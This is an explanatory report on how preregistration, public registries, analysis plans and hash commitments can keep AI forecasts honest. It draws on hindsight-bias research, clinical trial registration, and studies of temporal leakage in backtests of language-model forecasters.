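# Preregistration and Precommitment as Models for AI Forecasting

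## Explaining results away after the fact, and ways of preventing it

Preregistration means depositing a dated description of a study's hypotheses, measures and analysis before anyone can see the results. Medical researchers and psychologists adopted it because people who already know a result tend to reinterpret the prediction, the standard or the result itself so that their earlier view still seems right, a habit called post hoc rationalisation. Precommitment is a broader idea, and means arranging things now so that a later change of mind is difficult or penalised. Both could be used in forecasting artificial intelligence (AI), where people dispute whether a prediction came true and whether it ever mattered.

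The best-known case of explaining a result away comes from chess. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat every human player. A program that good would have general intelligence, and might be too bored with chess to play. In February 1996, IBM's chess machine Deep Blue won the opening game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter remarked that he used to think chess required thought, but now believed computers were merely overtaking people in certain activities that had seemed to need intelligence. Deep Blue, which was built only for chess, won the return match in 1997, but by then winning at chess no longer counted as a sign of general intelligence.

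Hofstadter had forecast that no pure chess program would beat everyone, relying on the standard that chess at that level takes general intelligence. The forecast failed, and nothing he said later could change that. But he had good reason to revise the standard. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, so its victory was good evidence that chess is a poor test of general intelligence, and Hofstadter admitted that he had changed his mind. It would have been evasive to claim that nobody serious had ever thought chess mattered.

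### When dropping a standard is right

The same dispute is now taking place in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, Erik Hoel granted that new knowledge of this kind had been his "highest bar" for AI, but argued that one result did not settle how capable the models were becoming. A mathematician had got the same disproof from a publicly available model with a few hints, and OpenAI had not shown that older models would fail. Hoel conceded that the goalposts were moving, but justified moving them on the grounds that intellectual work looks more complicated from close up. His demand for a comparison with older models is fair, since it would have been equally fair before the announcement. But he also asked why AI was not solving many more problems,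 and by July Fortune (2026) was reporting on an AI counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.

In that article the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said the human contribution is understanding why a result holds, well enough to regenerate it from the idea. A suspicious reader may see this as another retreat, but the standard at least was not invented in response to AI. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes Bill Thurston, a mathematician who died in 2012, as saying that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. A standard is far more useful if someone states it before a system meets it than if it appears afterwards. Noam Brown of OpenAI has stated a further one in advance. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, he said that the company's model Astra was not yet building new branches of mathematics.

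*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) dismisses "hypotheses that retreat before each new success" as dogma. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) offers a kinder reading, that new tests reflect a better understanding of what intelligence is. The Turing test, which measures whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, fits this reading fairly well. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, describes a proposal in *Science* to stop asking whether systems can imitate, match or replace humans, and the proposal's supporters argue openly for the change.

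To help tell the two apart, CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) recommended that analysts ask whether the opposite outcome would have surprised them. A similar test for a standard is to ask whether a failure would have counted as evidence. A sceptic who would have cited a failed proof as evidence against AI should not dismiss a successful one as irrelevant.

### Four errors

Suppose a forecaster says in January that there is a 20 per cent chance an AI system will pass a certain professional exam by December, and one does. She can now make four kinds of mistake, which need different remedies.

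A forecaster who gave an event a low probability in January may remember, after it happens in December, having said 50 per cent. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, once an outcome is known, how easily one could have predicted it. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before the event. The paper divides it into a distortion of memory ("I said it would happen"), a belief in inevitability ("it had to happen") and a belief in one's own foresight ("I knew it would happen"). The forecaster ought to use December's news in her next forecast, and goes wrong only when she judges January as if the news had been available then.

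A researcher may notice that an AI forecasting system did best on questions about case law, build a theory around that, and present the theory as one she had held all along. Norbert Kerr, in *HARKing* (1998), named this practice hypothesising after the results are known. The usual illustration is a Texan who fires at a barn, paints targets around the holes and claims to be a good shot. Mark Rubin, who retells the story in *The Costs of HARKing*, doubts that the practice harms science as much as Kerr feared, and thinks it premature to blame it for findings that fail to replicate. Even if Rubin is right, the practice gives a false impression of how well someone can predict. That is a serious problem in forecasting, where much of the point of a record is to find out whose predictions to trust.

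She may also decide how to mark the exam after seeing the answers, taking the best of ten attempts or leaving out an awkward section. Researchers do something similar when they try several analyses and report only those that reach statistical significance, a threshold conventionally set so that chance alone would cross it only 5 per cent of the time if there were no effect. This is called p-hacking, a term that Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) credits to the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn.

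Or she may change the standard, accepting the result but saying that the exam never showed anything. Experts' excuses for failed forecasts often change the standard too, as does outcome switching in clinical trials, where researchers report a main outcome other than the one they registered. Unlike p-hacking, which alters the result itself, changing the standard alters only what the result is taken to mean.

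### What people remember of their own forecasts

In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis writes that Hofstadter's prediction about chess seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, provided that hindsight is not deceiving him. Without a note from 1979, he can hardly be sure that he remembers his reaction correctly.

The classic experiment used Richard Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, a 1974 report that became a journal article in 1975, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students at two Israeli universities to give probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. The students did not know that a memory test would follow. Two weeks later for some groups, and months later for others, they filled in the questionnaire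 again with the items in a new order. They were asked to repeat their original numbers or, where they had forgotten, to give the numbers they would have given at the time. After that, they marked which events they believed had happened, often disagreeing with one another and with the press.

Fischhoff and Beyth counted a student as biased if more of the student's recalled probabilities had moved towards the believed outcome than away from it. About two-thirds of the students were biased. The share was roughly three-quarters for events they believed had happened and 57 per cent for events they believed had not, though chance could easily produce the latter figure. The shifts were large. On the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the median answers, an original 20 per cent for an event that then happened was remembered as about 61 per cent, and an original 80 per cent for one that did not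 happen was remembered as about 57 per cent. Some of those medians rest on five or fewer judgments, so the exact values deserve little weight.

For events that students believed had happened, 67 per cent showed the bias after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, the share fell from 64 to 51 per cent. (The CIA's retelling has the bias growing over time for both kinds of event, contrary to the original figures.) Attrition was also a problem, as only 53 per cent of the original respondents were in class for the second questionnaire, though Fischhoff and Beyth reached some of the others by post.

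Later experiments with other materials support the memory effect. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) reproduced it in people who judged the same scenarios with and without knowledge of the outcome. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021), recalled expectations again shifted towards what had happened, but ratings of the outcome's foreseeability and inevitability fell.

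A separate experiment that Fischhoff published in 1975 has held up less well. People read about events such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas, and some were told an ending before they judged how likely each possible ending had been. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the experiment. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and the other two failed. So the tendency to misquote one's own forecasts looks better established than the tendency to find the past inevitable, and a record of forecasts can correct a misquotation.

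A recorded forecast has to be consulted to protect against hindsight bias. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecast what they would have said before the trips. Over 60 per cent of them showed the bias, much like the students who had given numerical forecasts, so making a forecast gave little protection by itself. Warnings didn't help either in a study described in the CIA chapter, where experimenters told a group about the bias and asked its members to compensate for it.

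When people remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were, they lose the chance to learn from their surprises. By the students' own account, a tenth of the events they had originally given no chance took place, but hardly any of the events they remembered rating as unlikely did. Fischhoff later wrote, in a passage that the essay *Hindsight bias* quotes, that people who forget their surprises this way subject their hypotheses to "inordinately weak tests".

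### How flexible analysis manufactures findings

Remembering a prediction accurately doesn't prevent false positives if researchers can change the analysis after seeing the data. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments with no real effect. They drew 20 observations for each of two conditions from the same normal distribution, so any significant difference was a false positive. A single test chosen beforehand would produce one 5 per cent of the time. They then left some choices open until after the data arrived, and used 15,000 simulated samples to measure how often at least one version of the analysis was significant.

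| Choice left open | False positives |
|---|---|
| Which of two related measures to use, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per condition if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| Whether to control for gender or its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Which of three conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| Measures and extra observations together | 14.4% |
| Measures, extra observations and gender | 30.9% |
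| All four | 60.7% |

None of these choices looks like misconduct, and Simmons and colleagues assumed that most researchers who make them are sincere. But each further analysis gives researchers another chance to get a positive result by luck.

"False-Positive Psychology" reports an experiment showing how flexible data collection and analysis can produce a false result. Students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were, according to their birth dates, nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard an instrumental piece, a significant difference (p = .040). The experimenters had in fact tested 34 students but first reported only 20. They had also dropped a third song, collected a dozen or so measures, and checked the results after about every ten participants with no rule for when to stop. Without an adjustment for the age of each student's father, the effect was no longer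 significant (p = .33).

The simulation shows what flexibility can do, but not how much of it researchers use. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) objects that many later articles cited the simulation paper as evidence of a high rate of false positives in the psychological literature, although the simulation did not measure that rate.

Hoel complained that outsiders could not know how many prompts or problems OpenAI had tried before its disproof. The number of attempts doesn't affect whether a proof is correct, but it matters a lot for what one can infer from the proof about the model's reliability. Selection is a bigger problem for benchmark scores, because the choice of attempts and questions can change the score itself.

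### Five devices

The first remedy Simmons and colleagues proposed was that researchers should choose a rule for ending data collection before it begins, and report that rule. Almost any rule would do, as long as it was chosen in advance. The devices in the rest of this report apply the same idea to other decisions.

A public record is a dated copy of a forecast or hypothesis that its author cannot quietly alter. It can correct hindsight bias if somebody looks it up. It can also expose HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), because readers have no reason to accept that a hypothesis missing from the record came before the results.

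A judging rule specifies in advance how someone will analyse the data and what will count as success. In a study, this rule is the analysis plan, and in a forecast it is the resolution criteria. It helps prevent p-hacking and later changes to the standard for success. It also makes it possible to check people's memory of their forecasts. As the CIA chapter notes, a recalled forecast can be compared with events only if the forecast was a number and the outcome was unambiguous. The agency's estimates seldom met both conditions.

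A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. It doesn't stop forecasters from changing their standard later, but it may make this less likely by bringing out objections early. A forecaster who imagines a system that passes the exam but is useless at the job may decide in January that the exam is the wrong test. A pre-mortem might also weaken hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that thinking of alternative explanations for an outcome reduces the bias, although they are referring to people who already know the outcome.

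In a commitment to update, a forecaster states in advance how much each possible result will change her confidence. This is meant to keep her from changing her standard after she sees the result. If she has written that a pass would double her estimate of AI's abilities, she cannot easily say later that a pass means nothing.

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition holds. By itself it prevents none of the four errors, and it can make it more tempting to change the standard, because admitting that the condition holds now means spending money or accepting a delay. An if-then commitment therefore needs a rule for judging even more than an ordinary forecast does.

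## Public registration of trials and of forecasts

The public record is the simplest of these devices, and medical researchers have used it the longest. Before treating the first patient in a trial, investigators enter a short description of it in a public database, which dates the entry and keeps earlier versions visible. If every team does this, the database also becomes a complete list of trials, including those that failed or were never written up.

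The complete list of trials is the hardest of these things to get. A company that tests a useless drug in twenty trials can expect about one of them to show a significant difference by chance. If it publishes only that trial, the article may be accurate in every detail and match an entry the company deposited years earlier, but readers will form a false belief about the drug. They can correct it only if they know about the other nineteen trials.

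A registry entry contains much less than an analysis plan. It may name the main outcome and the number of patients the investigators hope to recruit, but not how they will treat missing data or which statistical model they will fit, which leaves plenty of room for p-hacking. In PLOS Blogs' *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, Hilda Bastian reports from a Royal Society workshop that the brief entries in trial registries help greatly in showing which studies exist but do little to prevent questionable analysis. She describes a study of randomised trials in economics by Abel Brodeur and colleagues, in which preregistration alone made no difference to signs of p-hacking, but full analysis plans seemed to reduce them. Bastian also points out that a registry reveals what is missing only if nearly everyone uses it.

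### How trial registration became routine

Researchers set up the first trial registries in the 1960s to help clinicians recruit patients. Maziarz writes in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that people only later saw them as a remedy for publication bias, the tendency of results without statistical significance to go unpublished. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov. At first, investigators had to describe the treatment and say which patients were eligible, but did not have to name a main outcome. Readers could therefore learn from an entry that a trial existed, but could not use it to detect outcome switching.

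Medical journals then made registration a condition of publication. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, in *Clinical Trial Registration*, announced that its eleven member journals, among them *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, would consider a trial only if its investigators had registered it by the time they enrolled the first patient. The editors wanted a world in which "every trial’s existence is part of the public record". The rule applied to trials that began enrolment after 1 July 2005, and older trials had until 13 September of that year to register. Each entry had to state the hypothesis, define the primary and secondary outcomes, and give the target number of patients, the main dates and the source of funding. The registry had to be free to read, open to anyone who wanted to register, and run by a non-profit body. The editors knew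 of only one that qualified, ClinicalTrials.gov.

The editors' only sanction against an unregistered trial was to refuse to consider the paper. They could not stop the trial or fine the people who ran it. Refusal is a serious threat to an academic whose career depends on publications, but it matters little to a company that would prefer to leave an awkward result unpublished.

Congress dealt with that case in 2007. Title VIII of that year's FDA Amendments Act obliges sponsors and certain investigators to submit information to ClinicalTrials.gov, according to *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. For trials that the Act covers, they must post results within a year of completion, whether or not they want to publish. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, can fine those who do not. But the law effectively came into force only for trials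 whose results fell due after January 2018, according to the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, an Oxford project that tracks compliance because the FDA does not do so publicly.

### Did registration change the results?

Large heart-disease trials provide evidence that registration matters. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published in 2000 or later. One trial in each group showed harm, and the rest showed no significant effect. All of the later trials were registered before publication, but none of the earlier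 ones were.

Kaplan and Irvin think that the earlier investigators had more freedom to measure many things and report whichever came out best. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If all twelve teams had made that measure their headline result, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48 to 56 per cent) would have been positive, depending on whether the two trials that succeeded on their main measure were among the twelve. That is close to the share before 2000, but it is an upper limit because some teams might not have switched measures even if they had been free to.

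The comparison still cannot show that registration caused the fall. The unregistered trials and the trials from before 2000 are the same 30 trials, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Kaplan and Irvin could dismiss some alternatives. Tougher comparisons do not explain the fall, for example, since 64 per cent of the later trials used a placebo, against 60 per cent of the earlier ones. Other explanations remain possible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had taken a direct part in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin state that their design does not allow causal inferences. A better test would compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years.

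The evidence on timing is also weaker than it looks, because Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, which may be years after the first patient enrolled. In their table, 12 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov. The aspirin arm of the Women's Health Study, for instance, dates from 1991, and its results were published in 2005. The investigators in these 12 trials may have registered before they saw the results, but they cannot have used ClinicalTrials.gov at the outset.

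Maziarz seems to misread the heart trials in citing them as evidence that registries have reduced publication bias. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because nearly all of them get published, and they found a main paper for all but 10 of the 84 they looked up. If registration had an effect, it probably came from making researchers publicly commit to a main outcome, since nearly all the trials were already being published.

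### Late entries and missing results

Investigators often register trials late. Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud (2022), in *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, examined 101 randomised trials with articles from 2018 to 2021 and found that investigators had registered 49 of them after the trial began. Some may have been only days late, and the study covers a single field. A late entry loses much of its value as a dated prediction because the investigators may already have seen some of the data, but it still adds the trial to the registry. Journals published all 101 trials, so the editors' threat evidently does not keep every late-registered trial out of print.

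Missing results are a bigger gap in the registry. On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, another law firm's guide, explains that the agency had looked at studies "highly likely" to fall under the reporting duty. Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026) puts the share without results at 29.6 per cent and the maximum penalty at $10,000 a day. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, checked the agency's public list of notices and found no fines in the previous five years. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reports that the FDA sent its most recent noncompliance letters in October, to Duchesnay and Addex.

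The European figures are harder to interpret. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an academic study that found half of Europe's medicine trials in breach of a new transparency law. The agency's latest figures show results missing for fewer than 10 per cent of the trials that owe them. Both figures could be right, because a sponsor who reports late has broken the law but no longer has a missing result. An independent dashboard gives a third rate, possibly because its makers cannot see which sponsors have received extensions. Bruckner adds that regulators do not appear to check the contents of uploaded documents, and that some of these documents lack basic outcome data. National regulators, who have to enforce the law, sometimes lacked the information to do so. One told Bruckner's organisation earlier in 2026 that it could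 not identify its overdue trials, a problem the European agency has since fixed.

Despite these failures, registries list the trials that should have reported, and nobody could calculate a figure like 29.6 per cent from the journals without such a list. Like a recorded forecast, the list is useful only if people read it. Systematic reviews are meant to gather all the evidence on a question, but Bastian mentions a finding that only 12 per cent of those in anaesthesiology included a search of the registries.

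### Which forecasts go on the list

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a public scorecard that records both hits and misses among what it calls the "loudest" AI predictions. By 4 September 2026 it had logged eleven predictions and settled five, of which one had come true. The hit was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, and Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

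The State of AI Report, an annual survey from the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, ends with about ten predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 graded forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48 per cent if only full hits count, or 57 per cent with half credit for partial hits.

The difference in hit rates does not show that Air Street's forecasters are more than twice as good as the famous people in the Ledger. Predictions usually become famous because they are extreme, and extreme predictions tend to fail. Some stay famous because they failed. The Ledger's history also shows that its editors entered Hinton's prediction in June 2026, five years after its deadline. Anyone who picks forecasts once the outcomes are known can get almost any hit rate, even without meaning to. The Ledger is good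 for holding Hinton to a particular remark, but its 20 per cent is not an estimate of how often he, or anybody else, is right about AI.

The State of AI Report's hit rate reflects its forecasting record because it includes the misses. The 2018 report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The 2019 report marked this as a miss, and it is still counted as one, although chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022. Someone working from memory might be tempted to count it as an early success. The full list also lets readers see which subjects the report forecasts poorly. With half credit for partial hits, its forecasts from 2018 to 2024 scored 75 per cent on industry and 38 per cent on investment. The investment score is weak for a report produced by a venture capital firm, but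 it is based on only four forecasts.

A complete list of forecasts leaves other problems unsolved. Air Street grades its own predictions, and it advises readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion. Counting every partial hit in full would raise the overall hit rate to 67 per cent. The ten forecasts made in 2025 produced two hits and five partial hits, so their hit rate ranges from 20 to 70 per cent depending on how the partial hits are counted. As an investor in AI companies, Air Street has an interest in looking far-sighted, and perhaps in some of its predictions coming true. A forecaster can also raise her hit rate by predicting that nothing unusual will happen, a tactic Air Street says it avoids.

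"Complete" also needs a definition. Trials leave traces outside the registry, such as patients and grants, and Kaplan and Irvin used grant databases to find theirs. A forecast takes little effort to make and may leave no trace, so an outsider can check that the State of AI Report has graded every numbered prediction from the previous year, but not that it has included everything its authors predicted in interviews or in private. The practical solution is to fix the list before the outcomes are known, either by publishing a closed batch on a known date or by letting someone else choose the questions, as the organisers of the LEAP expert panel do.

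### Dating a forecast without revealing it

Some forecasters have good reasons not to publish immediately. An employee of an AI company may base a forecast on unreleased work, and a biosecurity researcher may not want to draw attention to the capability that worries her. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors expected drug companies to complain similarly that registration would expose their plans to competitors, and replied that greater public confidence would make up for this disadvantage. Forecasters can get around the problem without disclosure.

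A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to find a second text that produces the same string.

To use a hash function, the forecaster writes out her forecast in full, including the probability, the deadline and the resolution criteria, and adds a long random string. She runs this text through the function and posts the result somewhere that dates her post and does not let her edit it. When she is ready, she publishes the forecast and the random string, and anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that she has changed nothing. Without the random string, a reader could guess the forecast early by hashing the same sentence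 with 10 per cent, 11 per cent and so on until a result matched.

A hash fixes the date and text of a forecast, but readers can't tell from it what other forecasts the forecaster made. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a forecaster could hash them all, wait for the outcomes and reveal only the correct set. The date and text would be genuine, but she would have shown no foresight. Revealing only the best three of twenty hashed guesses would mislead readers in the same way as the drug company's twenty trials.

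To prevent this, a forecaster can put all her forecasts for a period into one document, publish a single hash of it under her own name, and announce the day she will open it. Readers should count any hash she leaves unopened as a failed forecast. She could still post documents with different forecasts under other names, which cryptography cannot prevent. Preventing that requires an institution that accepts only one sealed list from each person.

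### When the forecaster may already know the answer

Dates matter differently when the forecaster is an AI system. The best test is to give the system open questions, wait for the outcomes and score its answers, but this can take months or years. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers therefore tend to run backtests. They take questions whose outcomes are already known, restrict the system to information from before a chosen date, and treat its answers as if it had given them on that date. Because the system actually answers after the outcome, the test is only as reliable as the restriction, and later information can get past it in several ways.

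A language model's training data can reveal the outcome it is asked to forecast. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a 2021 statement by the US Federal Reserve. If its training data include commentary from 2021 and 2022, the model can recall that inflation rose instead of inferring that it was about to. Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's training data, but Paleka and colleagues warn that this date is only a guideline. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it was unaware of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this might have been a guess, since the press had discussed the visit in October.

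The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. In 2021 it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a researcher can grade the question in 2025 only because she has died. A system given the test date can therefore infer the answer from the question's inclusion. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one forecasting set had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10 per cent in another were trivial for a similar reason.

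Search engines are a much larger source of leaks. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and searched Google for pages from before each question opened. For 71 per cent of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after that date, and for 41 per cent at least one page gave the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81 and 55 per cent. Some leaks came from old pages that had since been updated, and others from links to new stories on old articles. One page about NATO, supposedly last updated in 2020, mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. Omissions could also be clues. A timeline of US–Iranian conflict that ran to 2025 listed no war, which suggested that none had started by then.

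El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how much the leaks helped. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent every time earns 0.25. The model they tested scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major clues or answers. The comparison covered 93 questions for which the search had returned at least one page that gave away the answer, so it shows how much a bad leak can help, not how much leaks improve results in the average backtest.

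A partial leak can improve a forecast's score almost as much as a full one. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as moving an honest forecast some fraction *w* of the way towards the true outcome. The error shrinks to (1 − *w*) times its original size, and because the Brier score squares the error, the leak removes a share *w*(2 − *w*) of the honest score. Suppose a system would honestly have given 20 per cent to an event that happened, for a score of 0.64. If a faint memory of the news moves it halfway to the truth, it gives 60 per cent and scores 0.16, which is three-quarters of the improvement a full leak would produce. In this model, leaks also lower the score most for events that surprised people, where good forecasting would be most impressive.

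The usual check for leaks is to see whether a model does better on questions from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no answer could be in the training data. Relative to a human crowd, four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, which an auditor would take as a sign of leakage. The more likely explanation is that a model knows more about the world near its cutoff, and that this knowledge becomes outdated. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot distinguish this effect from leakage, however many questions are added.

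An auditor therefore needs a baseline for the scores. The auditor can look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually whereas memorised outcomes end abruptly. The auditor can also compare the scores with those of a second model that cannot have seen the answers but whose knowledge goes stale in the same way. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found one sign of leakage among the leading models. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check. The methods can miss small leaks, but the result is a reason to audit backtests instead of discarding them.

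Developers can instead register forecasts before the outcome exists, so the outcome cannot leak into them. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports a backtest and a live test of a system built by the investment firm Bridgewater. In the backtest, the system matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The researchers searched for leaks, which they call foreknowledge bias, and then ran the system on prediction markets that were still open. In that sample, which they describe as modest, it was highly competitive with the market consensus. Live tests also need a complete list of entries, because a developer who enters twenty versions of a system and reports only the best is again relying on luck.

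## Fixing in advance how a result will be judged

Even if a forecast is reliably dated, its author can still be free to decide afterwards what counts as success. Researchers try to remove that freedom with an analysis plan. A complete plan specifies the outcome, how to measure it, when to exclude participants, how to handle missing answers, which statistical model to use and what threshold counts as a positive result. Two people working independently from the same plan and data should reach the same answer.

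Suppose a team registers the hypothesis that free gym membership improves "health outcomes", and records blood pressure, weight, cholesterol, sick days and six other measures. It can report whichever measure improved and truthfully cite its registration. If the membership does nothing, the ten measures are independent, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing an improvement, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the team had registered only "systolic blood pressure after six months", and had fixed the rest of the analysis too, the chance would have been 5 per cent.

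*Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) gives "health outcomes" as an example of a vague entry and contrasts it with "incidence of cardiac arrest". When Brodeur and colleagues read the registrations of economics trials, they also classed "female empowerment" and "business practices" as vague, but accepted "test scores in math and language" as specific.

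A preregistration that names the measure can still leave choices about the analysis open. Röseler (2025), in *Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking*, shows that a prose plan does not fully prevent p-hacking, even for a statistic as simple as a correlation, unless the registration includes the analysis code. For example, a plan to "correlate exercise with blood pressure, excluding outliers" does not specify which values are outliers or which correlation coefficient to use. A script must specify both to run, and researchers can test it on invented data before the real data arrive. Code does not fix a badly chosen measure, however, and Röseler's argument concerns what a prose plan permits, not how often researchers take advantage of it.

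### Do preregistered studies report fewer successes?

P-hacking and HARKing produce some of the positive results in ordinary papers, so if preregistration prevents these practices, preregistered studies should report fewer positive results. Several teams have checked this in psychology. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) reviews their work and adds its own comparison.

The least encouraging result comes from van den Akker and colleagues (2024), who matched 193 preregistered psychology studies that had won a prize or a badge for preregistration with non-preregistered studies from the same year that cited much of the same literature. About 69 per cent of the results in the preregistered studies were positive, against 68 per cent in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but chance could easily explain the difference. The preregistered studies did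 have larger samples (a median of 216 participants against 116), and their researchers were more likely to have calculated beforehand how many participants they needed (55 per cent against 23 per cent). So people who preregister seem to plan better studies, but van den Akker and colleagues found no robust sign that they do less p-hacking or HARKing.

The study could have missed a moderate difference. With the share of positive results in ordinary studies at 68 per cent, its 99 per cent confidence interval allows a share of about 55 to 79 per cent in preregistered studies. The team also had to count results differently in the two groups. For preregistered studies, it looked up the result for each registered hypothesis. Ordinary studies had no such list, so it counted nearly everything in the results section, including minor tests that researchers may have had little reason to push towards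 a positive result. This probably lowered the share of positive results in the ordinary studies and may have hidden part of a real difference between the two groups.

For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper in principle before the results exist, so a disappointing result cannot prevent publication. Scheel and colleagues (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each paper and found support for it in 44 per cent of registered reports, against 96 per cent of ordinary papers. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) and Toth and colleagues (2021) mixed registered reports with ordinary preregistrations and found smaller gaps. Wiseman and Watt add two comparisons from parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. One is their own, and the other is an earlier study with Kornbrot of a journal that ran an early version of registered reports from 1976 to 1992.

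| Comparison | What the researchers had registered | Positive results, registered | Positive results, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Preregistrations only | 69% | 68% |
| Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot | Early registered reports, parapsychology | 8.4% | 28.4% |
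| Wiseman and Watt | Reviewed preregistrations, parapsychology | 16% | 46.6% |

Comparing rows is risky. The ordinary psychology papers range from 66 to 96 per cent positive, and this seems to be mostly because the teams counted differently. Scheel and colleagues, for instance, searched for ordinary papers containing the phrase "test the hypothesis" and used only the first hypothesis in each, probably the one the authors cared about most. The gap within each row is more informative. It is widest for registered reports, as one would expect, because they prevent publication bias as well as p-hacking.

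Parapsychology is a useful place to test preregistration because, if psychic powers do not exist, every positive result is false. Since 2012, a registry at the University of Edinburgh has accepted plans for parapsychology experiments. Its administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study and have asked for revisions to almost all of them. Once testing starts, nobody can change or withdraw the plan. The data supported 16 of the 100 hypotheses tested under these plans, compared with 95 of 204 in ordinary papers from the same journals and years. Wiseman and Watt think the review explains why they found a large difference where van den Akker and colleagues found none, since most psychology registries accept whatever researchers send them.

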